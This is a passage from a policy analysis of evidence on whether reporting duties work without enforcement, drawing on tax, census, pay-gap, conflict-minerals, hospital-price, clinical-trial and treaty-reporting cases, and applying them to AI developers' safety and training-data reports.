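Detroit's results also fit the updating example. For each extra year in which the city had identified someone as a nonfiler, the response rate was about half a percentage point lower, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. People identified repeatedly may have learned that nothing happens to nonfilers, or they may be the most determined nonfilers, because anyone easier to persuade would have filed earlier. The trial can't separate these explanations. Even when the letter mentioned the penalty, about 90% of the people it was sent to didn't file, though the post office delivered only a little over half of the certified letters.

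### What the word "mandatory" does

National statistics offices have tried roughly the opposite, removing a legal duty that they almost never enforced. The American Community Survey, which asks US households about subjects such as work and housing, was mandatory from the start. After Congress asked what would happen if it were voluntary, the US Census Bureau sent voluntary versions of its letters to about 52,000 addresses in March and April 2003. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) reports that 38.8% of the households reached by post returned the form, compared with 59.5% a year earlier. Among households that got the mandatory wording in the same two months of 2003, 57.3% replied, so very little of the fall came from the change of year.

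The Census Bureau then telephoned households that hadn't answered and visited a sample of those that still didn't respond. The voluntary survey's final response rate rose to about 93%, not far below the 98% for the mandatory one. Visits cost about ten times as much as letters and calls, and Griffin and colleagues estimated that an equally reliable voluntary survey would cost at least $59 million more a year. Households that took part answered over 94% of the required questions under either version, so the wording mainly affected whether people replied, not how complete their replies were.

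The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* warns that the test was not a randomised experiment. This matters most for the calls and visits, because the bureau used only voluntary methods for those in 2003 and had to compare them with the year before. People may also misjudge what influences them. When the bureau tried out the letters beforehand, participants tended to think their own view of the survey would influence them more than the law would (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003). Some who read the mandatory letter didn't realise the survey was mandatory.

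In 2011 Canada's government replaced the mandatory long census form with a voluntary National Household Survey, whose content was basically the same, according to the Statistics Canada researchers Hamel and Laniel. Statistics Canada's *National Household Survey* (2012) records a 94% response to the mandatory form in 2006. Wayne Smith, who then ran the agency, told a parliamentary committee that the voluntary survey reached about 69%, or 77% after allowing for its design. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he put the response to the short census form, which was still mandatory, at about 98%, so Canadians had not become less willing to fill in official forms in general.

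According to the record on openparliament.ca, a minister defended the result in Parliament by pointing out that the response rate was well above the 50% target and that more households had answered than in 2006. More households answered because Statistics Canada had sent the survey to one household in three, up from one in five. An authority that wants reports from a few dozen AI companies can't make up for refusals by writing to more of them.

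It isn't clear why the word has this effect when prosecutions are so rare. People may fear a penalty without knowing how unlikely it is, or they may feel obliged to obey the law. Detroit's results fit fear better, because the appeal to civic pride did not do measurably better than a plain request. But telling people that something is their legal duty is different from telling them that their city needs the money, so a sense of duty could still explain part of the census results.

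### Why AI companies may respond differently

Tarn's lawyers would know how often an authority has fined anyone. Meiselman thought hardly any Detroit residents knew the penalty for not filing, and they had even less reason to know that the city never imposed it. The letter may have worked partly because they didn't know this. Large AI developers can also watch what happens to a few competitors, so they should learn much faster than households whether a threat is real.

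AI developers can also have much more at stake. A household survey takes a family some time, and the Detroit returns that showed tax due averaged $379. In the earlier example, an honest training-data summary cost Tarn an expected $50 million. A reminder is unlikely to change a decision of that size, particularly in a company that employs people to track deadlines. It might help a small open-source provider that has nobody in that job.

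But an authority can press a few large companies in more ways than a tax office can press tens of thousands of residents. Detroit had 42,754 suspected nonfilers who met the trial's criteria, far more than it could take to court. The AI Office wrote to far fewer companies and could investigate the largest of them one by one. It can also name them in public, and it will deal with the same companies for years under several duties. A company therefore has more reason than a household to fear a credible threat, but it will also be surer that the threat is empty if the authority has only a few cases to pursue and still does nothing.

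A company can also reply without committing to much, by asking for more time, disputing the demand's legal basis, or sending a long document that avoids the question. The tax and census trials mostly counted who replied, so they are a poor guide to whether a fifth letter would get a truthful report from a company that had already sent a vague one.

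## What happens to reporting when enforcement is removed or added?

Governments sometimes stop enforcing a reporting rule without repealing it, or raise the penalty without requiring anything new. Comparing what companies file before and after such a change gives better evidence about the effect of enforcement than comparing different rules, although something else has usually changed at the same time.

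### British employers in the pandemic

Large British employers must publish the gap between men's and women's pay every year. On 24 March 2020, eleven days before the deadline for private companies, the government and the Equality and Human Rights Commission suspended enforcement because of the coronavirus. Just over 3,000 employers had reported by then, compared with about 11,800 the year before, according to Mayer Brown's *Gender Pay Gap Reporting to be Voluntary in 2020* (2020). Brightmine's *Gender pay gap reporting and the impact of coronavirus (COVID-19)* reports a total of 4,939 by 4 April. Early in 2021 the total was still just under 6,000, just over half of the employers covered, according to Personnel Today's *Government yet to confirm this year's gender pay gap reporting round*.

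Three thousand employers had filed while the penalty was still in force, so this doesn't show that half of employers will report without one. If about as many employers were due to report as in the previous year, some 8,800 hadn't filed when enforcement stopped, and just under 3,000 of those, or about a third, filed anyway. Most of them filed before the old deadline, so they had probably finished the work already.

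The pandemic is an obvious confounder, since many employers had closed their offices and were working out how to pay their staff. Its effect may have been smaller than it seems, because the figures described pay in spring 2019 and many employers could have calculated them months earlier. A more serious confounder is that the government withdrew the demand along with the penalty, announcing in *Employers do not have to report gender pay gaps* (Government Equalities Office, 2020) that there would be "no expectation on employers to report their data". Employers that normally reported out of a sense of duty no longer had that reason to report. Fewer employers would probably have stopped reporting if the government had suspended only the penalty.

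### Conflict minerals after 2017

American regulators came closer to removing only the penalty. Since 2014, companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to file a yearly form if their products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo sell and tax these minerals. A company must ask where its minerals came from. If they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must also investigate its suppliers and file a longer conflict minerals report. A company that describes its products as conflict free must also get an independent audit. The law doesn't penalise a company for finding that its purchases supported armed groups, provided it reports this.

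In 2017 the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed the short form on conflict minerals without the longer report. This applied even to companies that the rule required to file the longer report, according to the law firm Cooley (2018), but most of them filed it anyway. A study by the consultancy Development International, summarised by Cooley, found that the vast majority of companies were still filing conflict minerals reports that year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviews a random sample of the filings every year. Only three companies in its 2017 sample cited the staff statement as a reason for leaving out the longer report.

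The yearly counts in the table come from Development International for 2016 and 2017 and from GAO (2019) for 2018. The percentages cover companies that investigated their suppliers. They come from GAO's reviews, as reported in Machine Design's *Conflict Minerals in the Supply Chain* and Jim Hamilton's blog (2020).

| Year of filing | Companies filing | Traced minerals to the region, or to scrap or recycling | Could not confirm the source | Filings with an audit |
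|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 1,220 | 39% | 55% | 19 |
| 2017 | 1,153 | 37% | 47% | 16 |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 35% | 61% | 14 |
| 2019 | – | 17% | – | – |

Fewer companies filed each year, but the decline began before the statement. According to the news report *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, 1,321 companies filed in 2014 and 1,005 in 2022. The number fell by about 50 a year up to 2016 and about 36 a year afterwards, so the statement doesn't seem to have sped up the decline. This is unsurprising, because the staff had only excused companies from the longer report and still expected the short form.

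Companies may have kept filing the longer report for several reasons. They had already built systems for tracing minerals, and the statement came shortly before the 2017 filings were due. Enforcement also remained possible. SEC staff told GAO that their guidance did not bind the commission, which could still take action against companies that failed to report on their investigations (Cooley 2019). In the deterrence inequality, *p* had fallen, but a company couldn't safely treat it as zero.

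The content of the reports is more worrying. The share of companies that traced their minerals to the region halved in 2019, to a level GAO called significantly lower than in earlier years. Weaker enforcement is one possible explanation, especially because some companies told GAO that the staff's guidance had confused suppliers and made them reluctant or slow to share information. But GAO found the drop puzzling, and companies might also have bought less from the region. The changes before 2019 are harder to interpret because GAO works from a sample, and the share of companies that couldn't confirm a source fell before it rose.

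Industry sources later told GAO that companies may be filing incomplete reports, or none, because they think the SEC is unlikely to act. This account of companies' motives isn't a measurement, but it is consistent with the possibility that a rule can lose its effect slowly. Outsiders had checked very few of the reports, and even in 2016, fewer than 2% of filings included an audit.

### A larger fine for hospitals

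Since January 2021, US hospitals have had to publish the prices they negotiate with insurers. They must post a machine-readable file of all their prices and show the prices of common services in a form that patients can use. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule, could at first fine a hospital $300 a day, or $109,500 a year. From January 2022 it could fine a hospital $10 per bed per day, with a daily minimum of $300 and a daily maximum of $5,500. A hospital with 550 or more beds could then be fined about $2 million a year.

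Kong and Ji (2023), in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again a year later. The share with a file of negotiated prices rose from 70.4% to 87.7%. During that time, CMS fined only two hospitals, for a total of $1.2 million.

The larger fine may not explain the whole 17-point increase, because hospitals had also had another year to prepare. Kong and Ji separated the two effects by using the fact that the new fine rises with the number of beds only between 30 and 550. If big hospitals had improved more simply because they had better data systems, improvement should have kept growing with size outside that range too, but it didn't. Within the range, hospitals that faced a bigger increase in the fine improved more, though the effect was a modest 2.9 points for each extra $500,000. Kong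 and Ji calculated that the average increase in the fine explained 13% of the improvement, or a little over two points.

Enforcement may also have contributed to the other 15 points. The method only detects differences between hospitals facing larger and smaller fines, so it misses anything that made all of them more worried. The two fines may have done that. CMS officials writing in Health Affairs (2023) also describe website checks, fuller compliance reviews and an online form for public complaints, any of which could have raised every hospital's chance of a penalty. The 15 points could also come from hospitals finishing the work, and the study can't separate these causes.

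These figures count a hospital as compliant if it posted any negotiated prices. Stricter tests give much lower rates. Advisory Board (2024) reports that only 14% of the 50 hospitals it checked three months after the rule began appeared to have followed every guideline. A study summarised in the Lown Institute's *Hospital price transparency still lags a year after new rule* found that 6% of hospitals met all the requirements. *Large Variations in the Prices of Urologic Procedures at Academic Medical Centers* found that 29% of 153 academic hospitals were compliant about a year after the rule took effect.

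The best official check is *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Of the 100 hospitals sampled, 37 broke at least one of the two main requirements. According to Healthcare Dive, 34 had problems with the machine-readable file and 14 with the display for patients, so 11 failed on both. The inspector general estimated from the sample that 46% of hospitals nationwide did not fully comply, according to Axios' *Hospital price transparency dips* (2024).

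The American Hospital Association replied that hospitals had improved since the inspector general's analysis in early 2023. But that analysis can be compared with Kong and Ji's second check, which took place only weeks earlier. Around then, nearly 88% of hospitals had posted some prices, and only about 54% had done everything the rule required. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that around a third of hospitals had reported only in part. Kong and Ji call this "quasi-compliance", in which a hospital posts prices that few people will be able to find, in the hope of avoiding a fine.

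A strict test can also exaggerate noncompliance. Becker's Hospital Review's *34.5% of hospitals complying with price transparency rule, report says* describes how Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital chain, went from 98% of its hospitals in full compliance to none in one outside group's count. Kaiser had begun posting several files for each hospital instead of one. Patients and researchers could presumably still read the files.

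Researchers also disagree about why the remaining hospitals didn't comply. Kong and Ji doubt that they lacked resources, since 82% of the smallest hospitals had complied by the end of 2022. However, *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* found that hospitals with more disadvantaged patients complied less and suggested that they needed technical help more than fines. Using prices disclosed by insurers, it also found that hospitals that had published nothing often charged lower facility fees than those that complied. Inferring high prices from a hospital's silence, as in the unravelling argument, would therefore often have been wrong.

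### Does a law work before anyone is prosecuted?

Comparisons between countries cover more cases, but they measure the effects of enforcement less directly. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had laws that ban company insiders from trading shares on private information, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. The United States passed its law in 1934 and first prosecuted someone in 1961, while Mexico had not used its 1975 law by the end of 1998.

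Bhattacharya and Daouk looked at the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a country's shares. This return should fall if investors become less afraid of trading against someone who knows more than they do. It didn't change when a country introduced a law against insider trading, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution.

This fits the updating example, in which one sanction can do a lot to convince companies that a regulator is serious. But a country that starts prosecuting insiders may also be improving its courts and regulators generally, and investors may be responding to those improvements. A prosecution might also reassure people about only one kind of offence. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives the example of shadow trading, in which an insider uses private information to trade the shares of a competitor or supplier. European law formally bans it, but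 regulators are much keener to pursue insiders who trade their own company's shares.

### Can an unenforced law be worse than no law?

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, argued that an unenforced law can be worse than no law. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all obeyed a rule, but each person gains by breaking it. Suppose two traders each get 3 if both obey the rule and 1 if both break it. If only one obeys, that trader gets 0 and the other gets 4. Without a law, both break the rule and get 1 each. With an enforced law, both obey and get 3 each. If the law isn't enforced, and one trader obeys out of conscience or caution while the other doesn't, the obedient trader gets 0, less than the 1 they would get with no law.

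With insider trading, the companies that sell shares can also lose. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $90 or $110, and there are two insiders for every ordinary trader. Each insider has a tip that is right 60% of the time, so an insider told that the share will be worth $90 expects it to be worth $98. With no law, all the insiders trade. Two-thirds of the sellers are then insiders, and a dealer who wants to break even will pay about $98.67 for a share.

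Now the country bans insider trading but doesn't enforce the ban, and half of the insiders stop. The rest have fewer rivals, so they can trade more, and it becomes worth paying to find out what the share is worth. Half of the sellers are now insiders who know the share is worth only $90, so the dealer cuts the price to $95, and a company that sells shares to raise money gets less for them.

The result depends heavily on the numbers in the model. If the tips had been right 90% of the time to begin with, the dealer would have paid about $94.67 without a law, and the unenforced ban would have helped slightly. The result also requires that better information be neither so cheap that insiders would buy it even without a law nor so expensive that they would never buy it.

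Bhattacharya and Daouk tested the prediction with stock market data from 55 countries. In the 2004 version of their paper, they reported that the cost of equity rose when a country passed an insider-trading law and didn't enforce it. In the 2009 version, they found this only in emerging markets, with no significant effect in developed ones. They had predicted harm only where many insiders would ignore the law, so this difference supports their theory. They got a similar result when they compared countries by corruption, but not when they compared them by levels of trust, legal protection for small shareholders or the share of foreign investors. Shares also became harder to trade under an unenforced law in both emerging and developed markets.

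The tests allow for the possibility that countries pass laws because their markets are in trouble. The 2009 version also assumes that investors expect some enforcement when a law is new, and that this expectation falls to about 14% of its full value after two years without a prosecution. That assumption is plausible, but nobody measured what investors actually expected.

Evidence on how insiders behave supports only part of the mechanism. Pagnotta (2023), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, used data from 530 SEC investigations and found that insiders trade less aggressively when they face higher legal risk. So weak enforcement probably does embolden them, but this doesn't show that they trade more because honest insiders have dropped out. A 2005 study by Arturo Bris, which Bhattacharya and Daouk cite, comes closer to showing this. It found that insider trading became more profitable after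 enforcement began, and Bris suggested this was because the few remaining insiders had less competition. If he is right, enforcement can cause the same problem as an unenforced law, at least when it removes only some offenders.

Only part of this theory applies to reporting demands. An AI developer that honestly reports an incident could lose customers to a rival that reports nothing, so an unenforced duty can put the more honest company at a disadvantage. But the theory also requires that the forbidden act protect a company from others who do the same. Bhattacharya and Daouk say that their result doesn't extend to pollution laws because polluting a river doesn't protect a factory from its neighbour's pollution. Hiding an incident doesn't protect a developer from its rivals' hidden incidents either. And a company that already reports nothing can't report less when a rival becomes more open.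 An unenforced reporting duty could still do harm by making the public think that somebody is checking, but Bhattacharya and Daouk's model and data don't test that.

### When accounting rules and enforcement changed together

Accounting is a closer parallel because the companies involved were already filing reports. In the 2000s, many countries made listed companies adopt International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Several studies then found that shares had become more liquid, meaning investors could buy and sell them more easily and cheaply. Better accounts could explain this, since investors who trust a company's figures have less reason to fear that the other party to a trade knows more than they do.

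In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) examined whether the new reporting rules were responsible for gains in liquidity. Across all countries, the rules had little effect. The gains appeared in only five EU countries, all of which had substantially changed how they enforced reporting at about the same time. In an earlier summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012), they mention that these countries had created specific enforcement bodies.

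Two comparisons support the finding. Countries that adopted the new rules without changing enforcement saw little benefit, even if they had strong legal systems. Companies that faced a change in enforcement but not in accounting rules had liquidity gains similar to those of companies that faced both. This suggests that stricter enforcement made existing rules work better and that better rules achieved little by themselves.

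*A missing link* found evidence that some companies left regulated stock exchanges, and so escaped the duty to use IFRS, when the costs outweighed the benefits. If those companies were unlike the ones that stayed, their departure could explain part of the apparent improvement. Liquidity is also an indirect measure. Investors may trust accounts more because the accounts have become more accurate, or only because they know that an authority now reads them.

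### Which levels of compliance moved?

The table sets each case against the four levels of compliance. It leaves out the insider-trading laws, which forbid conduct and don't require reports.

| Case | Reports filed | Complete | Accurate | Conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pay gap, penalty and demand suspended | Down by about half | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Conflict minerals, enforcement of the longer report waived | Slow decline, no faster than before | Possibly worse by 2019 | Few audits before or after | No sign that enforcement mattered |
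| Hospital prices, larger fines | Up 17 points, about two of them because of the larger fines | Probably up, but far behind filing | Not measured | Prices still varied widely a year after the rule began |
| IFRS, stronger enforcement | Companies already filed | Possibly better | Possibly better, judging by liquidity | Not measured |

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* is the most relevant check on conduct. It found that peace and security in Congo had not improved with the disclosure rule. More than 100 armed groups operate in the region, so a company could have changed its suppliers without visibly reducing the violence. But the result held under both strong and weak enforcement, and it is not clear that a bigger fine for failing to report would have changed it.

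Filing fell most sharply in Britain, where officials told employers they no longer expected reports. Survey responses fell in a similar way when census letters stopped saying that a reply was mandatory. Filing barely changed in the United States, where the conflict-minerals rule still existed and the SEC could still decide to enforce it. The EU's penalty-free first year was more like the American case, so there was less reason to expect a fall as large as Britain's, at least among companies that could easily provide an honest summary.

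## When has repeated asking worked without sanctions?

In October 2018, the average major British university had posted 29% of the drug-trial results it owed to a public register. Less than three years later, the average was 91%. In between, a parliamentary committee with no power to issue fines wrote to the universities and told them to catch up. Few reporting demands have worked this well without a penalty, though the universities also faced other pressure.

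### American drug trials

The sponsor of a clinical trial, the organisation responsible for it, has an obvious reason to publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Doctors who see only the good ones will overestimate how well a treatment works. US law therefore requires many sponsors to post a summary of their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing a trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors that miss the deadline up to $10,000 a day until they post. But RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* notes that the FDA's list of notices shows no fines in the last five years.

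Sponsors report results for most trials even without sanctions. The FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of the trials that very likely fall under the law have no results on the register, so about 70% have at least some, submitted on time or late. On 30 March 2026, the agency messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Wicks and Clissold (2026) wrote in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that the FDA had "once again" reminded sponsors that reporting is not optional.

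Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) lists the FDA's escalating steps as a pre-notice, a formal notice of noncompliance and then a daily fine. The March messages were milder than any of these. If the agency keeps adding milder steps and never imposes fines, sponsors will learn that they can wait.

The recipients had about 1.4 outstanding trials each, so many of them may be occasional sponsors who forgot to report or got stuck in the register's quality checks, and a reminder could help them. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies that keep unfavourable results secret, and said they should publish regardless of the effect on their share price. Any results withheld for that reason would be the ones doctors most need and a reminder is least likely to produce.

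### Letters from a parliamentary committee

EU law also gave sponsors of drug trials 12 months to post their results. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 estimate by Ben Goldacre and colleagues that only 49.5% of trials on the EU register had reported as required. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors did especially badly. Goldacre had called for audits and individual accountability in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), and his team later built the EU Trials Tracker, a public website that checks whether each sponsor has posted the required results.

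The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry in 2018 and called for sanctions against sponsors that didn't report. In January 2019, its chair wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies, asking them to post their missing results by that summer. The chair added that the committee would then hold a public hearing and invite persistent offenders to explain themselves.

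Keestra and colleagues compared the tracker's figures for 20 universities before and after the letters. The totals below are sums of their figures for the individual universities.

| | October 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the universities' reporting rates | 29% | 91% |
| All due trials with results | 119 of 232 (51%) | 737 of 796 (93%) |
| Imperial College London | 5 of 19 | 93 of 97 |
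| Nottingham | 1 of 17 | 51 of 54 |
| Dundee | 50 of 61 | 67 of 68 |
| Cardiff | 2 of 10 | 26 of 36 |

The combined rate for 2018 is much higher than the average because Dundee, which had already reported most of its trials, accounted for about a quarter of all trials due.

The number of due trials also more than tripled. Newly finished trials explain some of this increase, but probably not all. The tracker counts a trial as due only if the register marks it as completed, so a university that corrects its old records has more results to report. Some universities may have protected their percentages by leaving finished trials marked as ongoing, which the tracker can't detect, but the growing totals suggest that many were correcting their records as well as posting results.

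Two comparisons suggest that the letters contributed to this. Keestra and colleagues point out that 26 major European research institutions had reported only 28% of their trials in a recent assessment. The EU duty to post results applied to drug trials there too, and the tracker was not limited to Britain, so a legal duty and a public website don't seem to have been enough by themselves. British universities also reported very little where the committee hadn't asked them to. Its letters covered only drug trials on the EU register, and in October 2020 UK universities had posted results for 10.2% of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

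The American register is a weaker comparison than it looks, because the universities mostly had no legal duty to post results there. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 overdue trials by the World Health Organization's standards. Only four of them clearly fell under US disclosure law, although a court ruling that year probably brought in more. The universities mostly did not report on the American register, but they lacked both the letter and the legal duty that applied where they did report, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

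The European comparison can't isolate the effect of the letters either, because campaign groups such as TranspariMED and AllTrials were pressing British universities at the same time. (One of the study's authors works for TranspariMED, though anyone can check the tracker's figures.) The universities may also have acted partly because they worried about the sanctions the committee had recommended. The study measured reporting only in October 2018 and June 2021, so it can't show whether reporting jumped before the summer deadline or rose steadily. The letters probably mattered a great deal, but they were backed by a legal duty and sent ahead of a hearing.

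Universities posted old results faster than they changed their rules. Keestra and colleagues scored the universities' written policies out of seven, and the average rose only from 2.8 to 4.6. Southampton scored zero in both years and still posted results for seven of its eight due trials. Imperial kept its old policy but said it now ran workshops for researchers and reminded them when results were due.

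These figures measure only whether a summary is on the register, not how good it is. A missing summary also doesn't always mean the results went unpublished. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, of 1,091 trials, 46% had results in a registry and 69% had results in a journal article.

### Governments that report on torture

Asking governments to report on torture is harder than asking universities for trial results. A country that joins the UN Convention Against Torture must send a report within a year, and then at least every four years, on its laws, on allegations of abuse and on what it has done about them. A committee of independent experts reads the report, questions the government's representatives in person and publishes recommendations, which the government's next report should respond to. Campaign groups can also send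 the committee their own accounts, called shadow reports. The committee typically receives more than five of these for each government report (Creamer and Simmons, 2019, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*).

In each round, the committee can correct a government's reading of the question. In 2006, for example, it told the United States that severe mental suffering can amount to torture even if it isn't prolonged. Its recommendations also tend to become more detailed with each review, which makes it harder for a government to repeat a vague answer.

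Many governments miss the deadlines. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 member states had never filed their first report, and another 37 had a later report overdue. Somalia's first report was 26 years overdue by then. The committee has begun to review countries that never sent a first report, so a government that doesn't report may still be questioned.

Creamer and Simmons tested whether these reviews reduce abuse. They followed 154 member states from 1988 to 2014, using a score that combines evidence on torture, killings, disappearances and similar abuses. The main difficulty is that the governments that report may be the ones that would have improved anyway. To reduce this bias, the researchers estimated each country's chance of being reviewed in a given year from its wealth, population, institutions, past human rights record and history of reviews. They then gave more weight to countries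 whose review status was unlikely given that estimate. In the simplest version of this method, a reviewed country that had a 20% chance of review counts five times, while one that had an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. After weighting, reviewed and unreviewed countries should be similar on everything the researchers measured.

A single review made almost no measurable difference. But countries that had been reviewed more times had better scores two years later, by about 0.235 standard deviations for each extra review. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 standard deviations between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the leadership of the police and the military.

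An effect nearly that large seems like a lot for a review every four years, and some of it may come from things the researchers couldn't measure, such as a government's will to reform. Their own test found that if reviewed countries had a hidden advantage of 0.1 points, less than half of the estimated effect, the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In an earlier study, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), Creamer and Simmons found that governments with more commitment to human rights and more capable institutions were more likely to report. The later study adjusts for both, but only through rough substitutes such as the number of human rights treaties a country has ratified.

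However, countries that never reported started with better average scores than those that did, and the reporting countries later overtook them. This is hard to explain if only well-behaved governments were willing to face the committee.

Countries also choose whether to join the convention. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* argues that if a government makes the decisions to join a treaty and to obey it at the same time, researchers should study the two decisions together. Creamer and Simmons looked only at countries that had joined. But joining may not show good intentions. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that authoritarian governments may sign without meaning to comply.

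The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote in 2013 that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter", a common view. Creamer and Simmons reply that nobody had tested this. In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018), they also found a significant positive effect for the UN convention on women's rights. Because these results come from one pair of researchers using similar methods, they give more reason to doubt that the reports are useless than to trust the exact size of the benefit.

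Creamer and Simmons argue that the reviews work mainly through domestic politics. The committee can't force a government to act, but its recommendations give campaigners, journalists and members of parliament something specific to demand. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2019), they add that officials learn from preparing reports and that the reviews help to develop the law. On this account, even an evasive report can be useful, because it gives critics a reason to publish what the government left out. They looked for signs of domestic pressure in Latin America, where they thought it was most likely. They expect much less from stable autocracies, where people who protest risk repression.

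Counting the reports filed would be misleading. Autocracies file reports but often whitewash their records. New democracies are much less likely to file, but their reports tend to be exceptionally good.

### Returns that hardly anyone reads

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking that countries obey its ban. In 1986, its members agreed to exchange information instead. Their yearly forms, due by 15 April, cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine factories.

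In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members sent a return, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues' *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). Participation has since improved, though members still disagree about whether it is required or only encouraged. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 113 returns for 2024, and the convention now has 189 members. The number of countries that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to a briefing by the convention's support unit recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

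Practical help may explain part of the rise. Since 2022, the support unit has trained 1,888 people from 145 member countries. Nine countries sent their first return in the first eight months of 2025, compared with one in 2020. Some officials lacked the technical knowledge to fill in the forms, and others had no legal authority to get the information from other ministries. Chayes and Chayes thought obstacles like these caused most failures to comply. But the number of returns had been rising since 2018, before most of this training, so help can't explain the whole rise.

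Even if every country filed a return, no body under the convention would have the job of analysing them. Outsiders can't analyse them properly either, because governments published only 31 of the 104 returns for 2023, by Shearer and colleagues' count. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit asked the officials who prepare returns whether they read other countries' returns. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 7% said they did so regularly and 59% said hardly ever or never. The forms have changed little since 1991, and a government can answer a section by ticking "nothing new to declare".

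Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts and concluded that the returns had not meaningfully increased confidence that countries were complying. The support unit points out that the returns weren't designed to assess compliance, so it would be unfair to judge them as inspections. But their stated purpose was to reduce doubts and suspicions, which they can't do for people who don't read them. The main benefit may be to the governments that file. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information had taught them about their own laboratories and the gaps in their laws.

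CBW Events says the forms are difficult to improve because simpler ones would be easier to complete but less informative, while more detailed ones might put countries off. Discussing the returns collectively might help more, and 77% of respondents to the workshop survey said they would see value in it. Members are still negotiating changes to the whole system, and CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the seventh revision of their working group's draft report went out on 27 August 2026.

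### What the successes had in common

The table compares the four cases on five conditions that might explain why asking worked. Four cases are too few to test these explanations.

| Condition | British drug trials | American drug trials | Torture convention | Biological weapons returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named respondent | Each university | Each sponsor | Each government | Each government |
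| Item that outsiders can check | Results on a public register | Results on a public register | Partly, using shadow reports | Rarely, since most returns are restricted |
| Reader who replies | Committee, with a hearing to follow | FDA, recently with reminders | Committee, in person and in public | Nobody has the job |
| Domestic allies | Campaigners and researchers | Researchers who track overdue trials | Campaigners, press and legislators, where they can act freely | Few, since most can't see the returns |
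| Low cost of compliance | Mostly staff time | Higher if the results are bad | High for abusive governments | Staff time, but some officials lack authority or expertise |

All four demands had named respondents, so naming alone doesn't explain much of the difference in results. The biological weapons returns differ most from the two successes in what happens after filing. A university that ignored the committee could expect to explain itself at a hearing, and a government that sends the torture committee a report with little detail will be questioned about it by people who have read other accounts. A government that sends a return with little detail on its laboratories will probably get no response.

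Being able to check a report matters partly because it gives allies evidence they can use. Campaigners could look up a university's missing results on the tracker and complain about a specific trial. Shadow reports on torture serve a similar purpose, but they take far more work, and the writers need access to victims or prisons and enough freedom to publish what they find.

Repeated asking is more likely to work when complying is easy and does little harm, but it can work even when it isn't. Universities had already run the trials and mostly needed someone to write up and upload the results, and they had no share price to protect. Admitting to torture can do a government much more damage. The torture committee still seems to have had some effect, though only after several reviews and years of pressure from other groups. A regulator that can't impose a penalty may therefore need to be more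 patient when its questions are more damaging to answer.

If an AI developer has released a model without the safety report it promised, everyone can see that the report is missing, and publishing tests it has already run may do it little harm. A letter with a deadline and a public hearing could work much as it did on the universities. British legislators have already written to Google DeepMind about its reporting. The same letter would probably not get a truthful training-data summary from a company like Tarn AI, which has far more to lose by publishing one. A committee chair seeking incident reports wouldn't know which companies to write to.

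## When does reporting become a formality?

British universities posted their missing trial results faster than they rewrote their reporting policies. Sociologists more often describe the opposite pattern, in which an organisation writes the policy, appoints someone to run it and then carries on as before.

### Why what organisations say drifts from what they do

John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this pattern decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations need approval as well as efficiency. A school without certified teachers and a recognised curriculum will struggle to attract pupils and money, whether or not these things help children learn. Organisations therefore adopt the structures people expect, but those structures can get in the way of daily work or conflict with each other. An organisation can avoid both problems by keeping the official structure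 for outsiders and letting staff work as they see fit.

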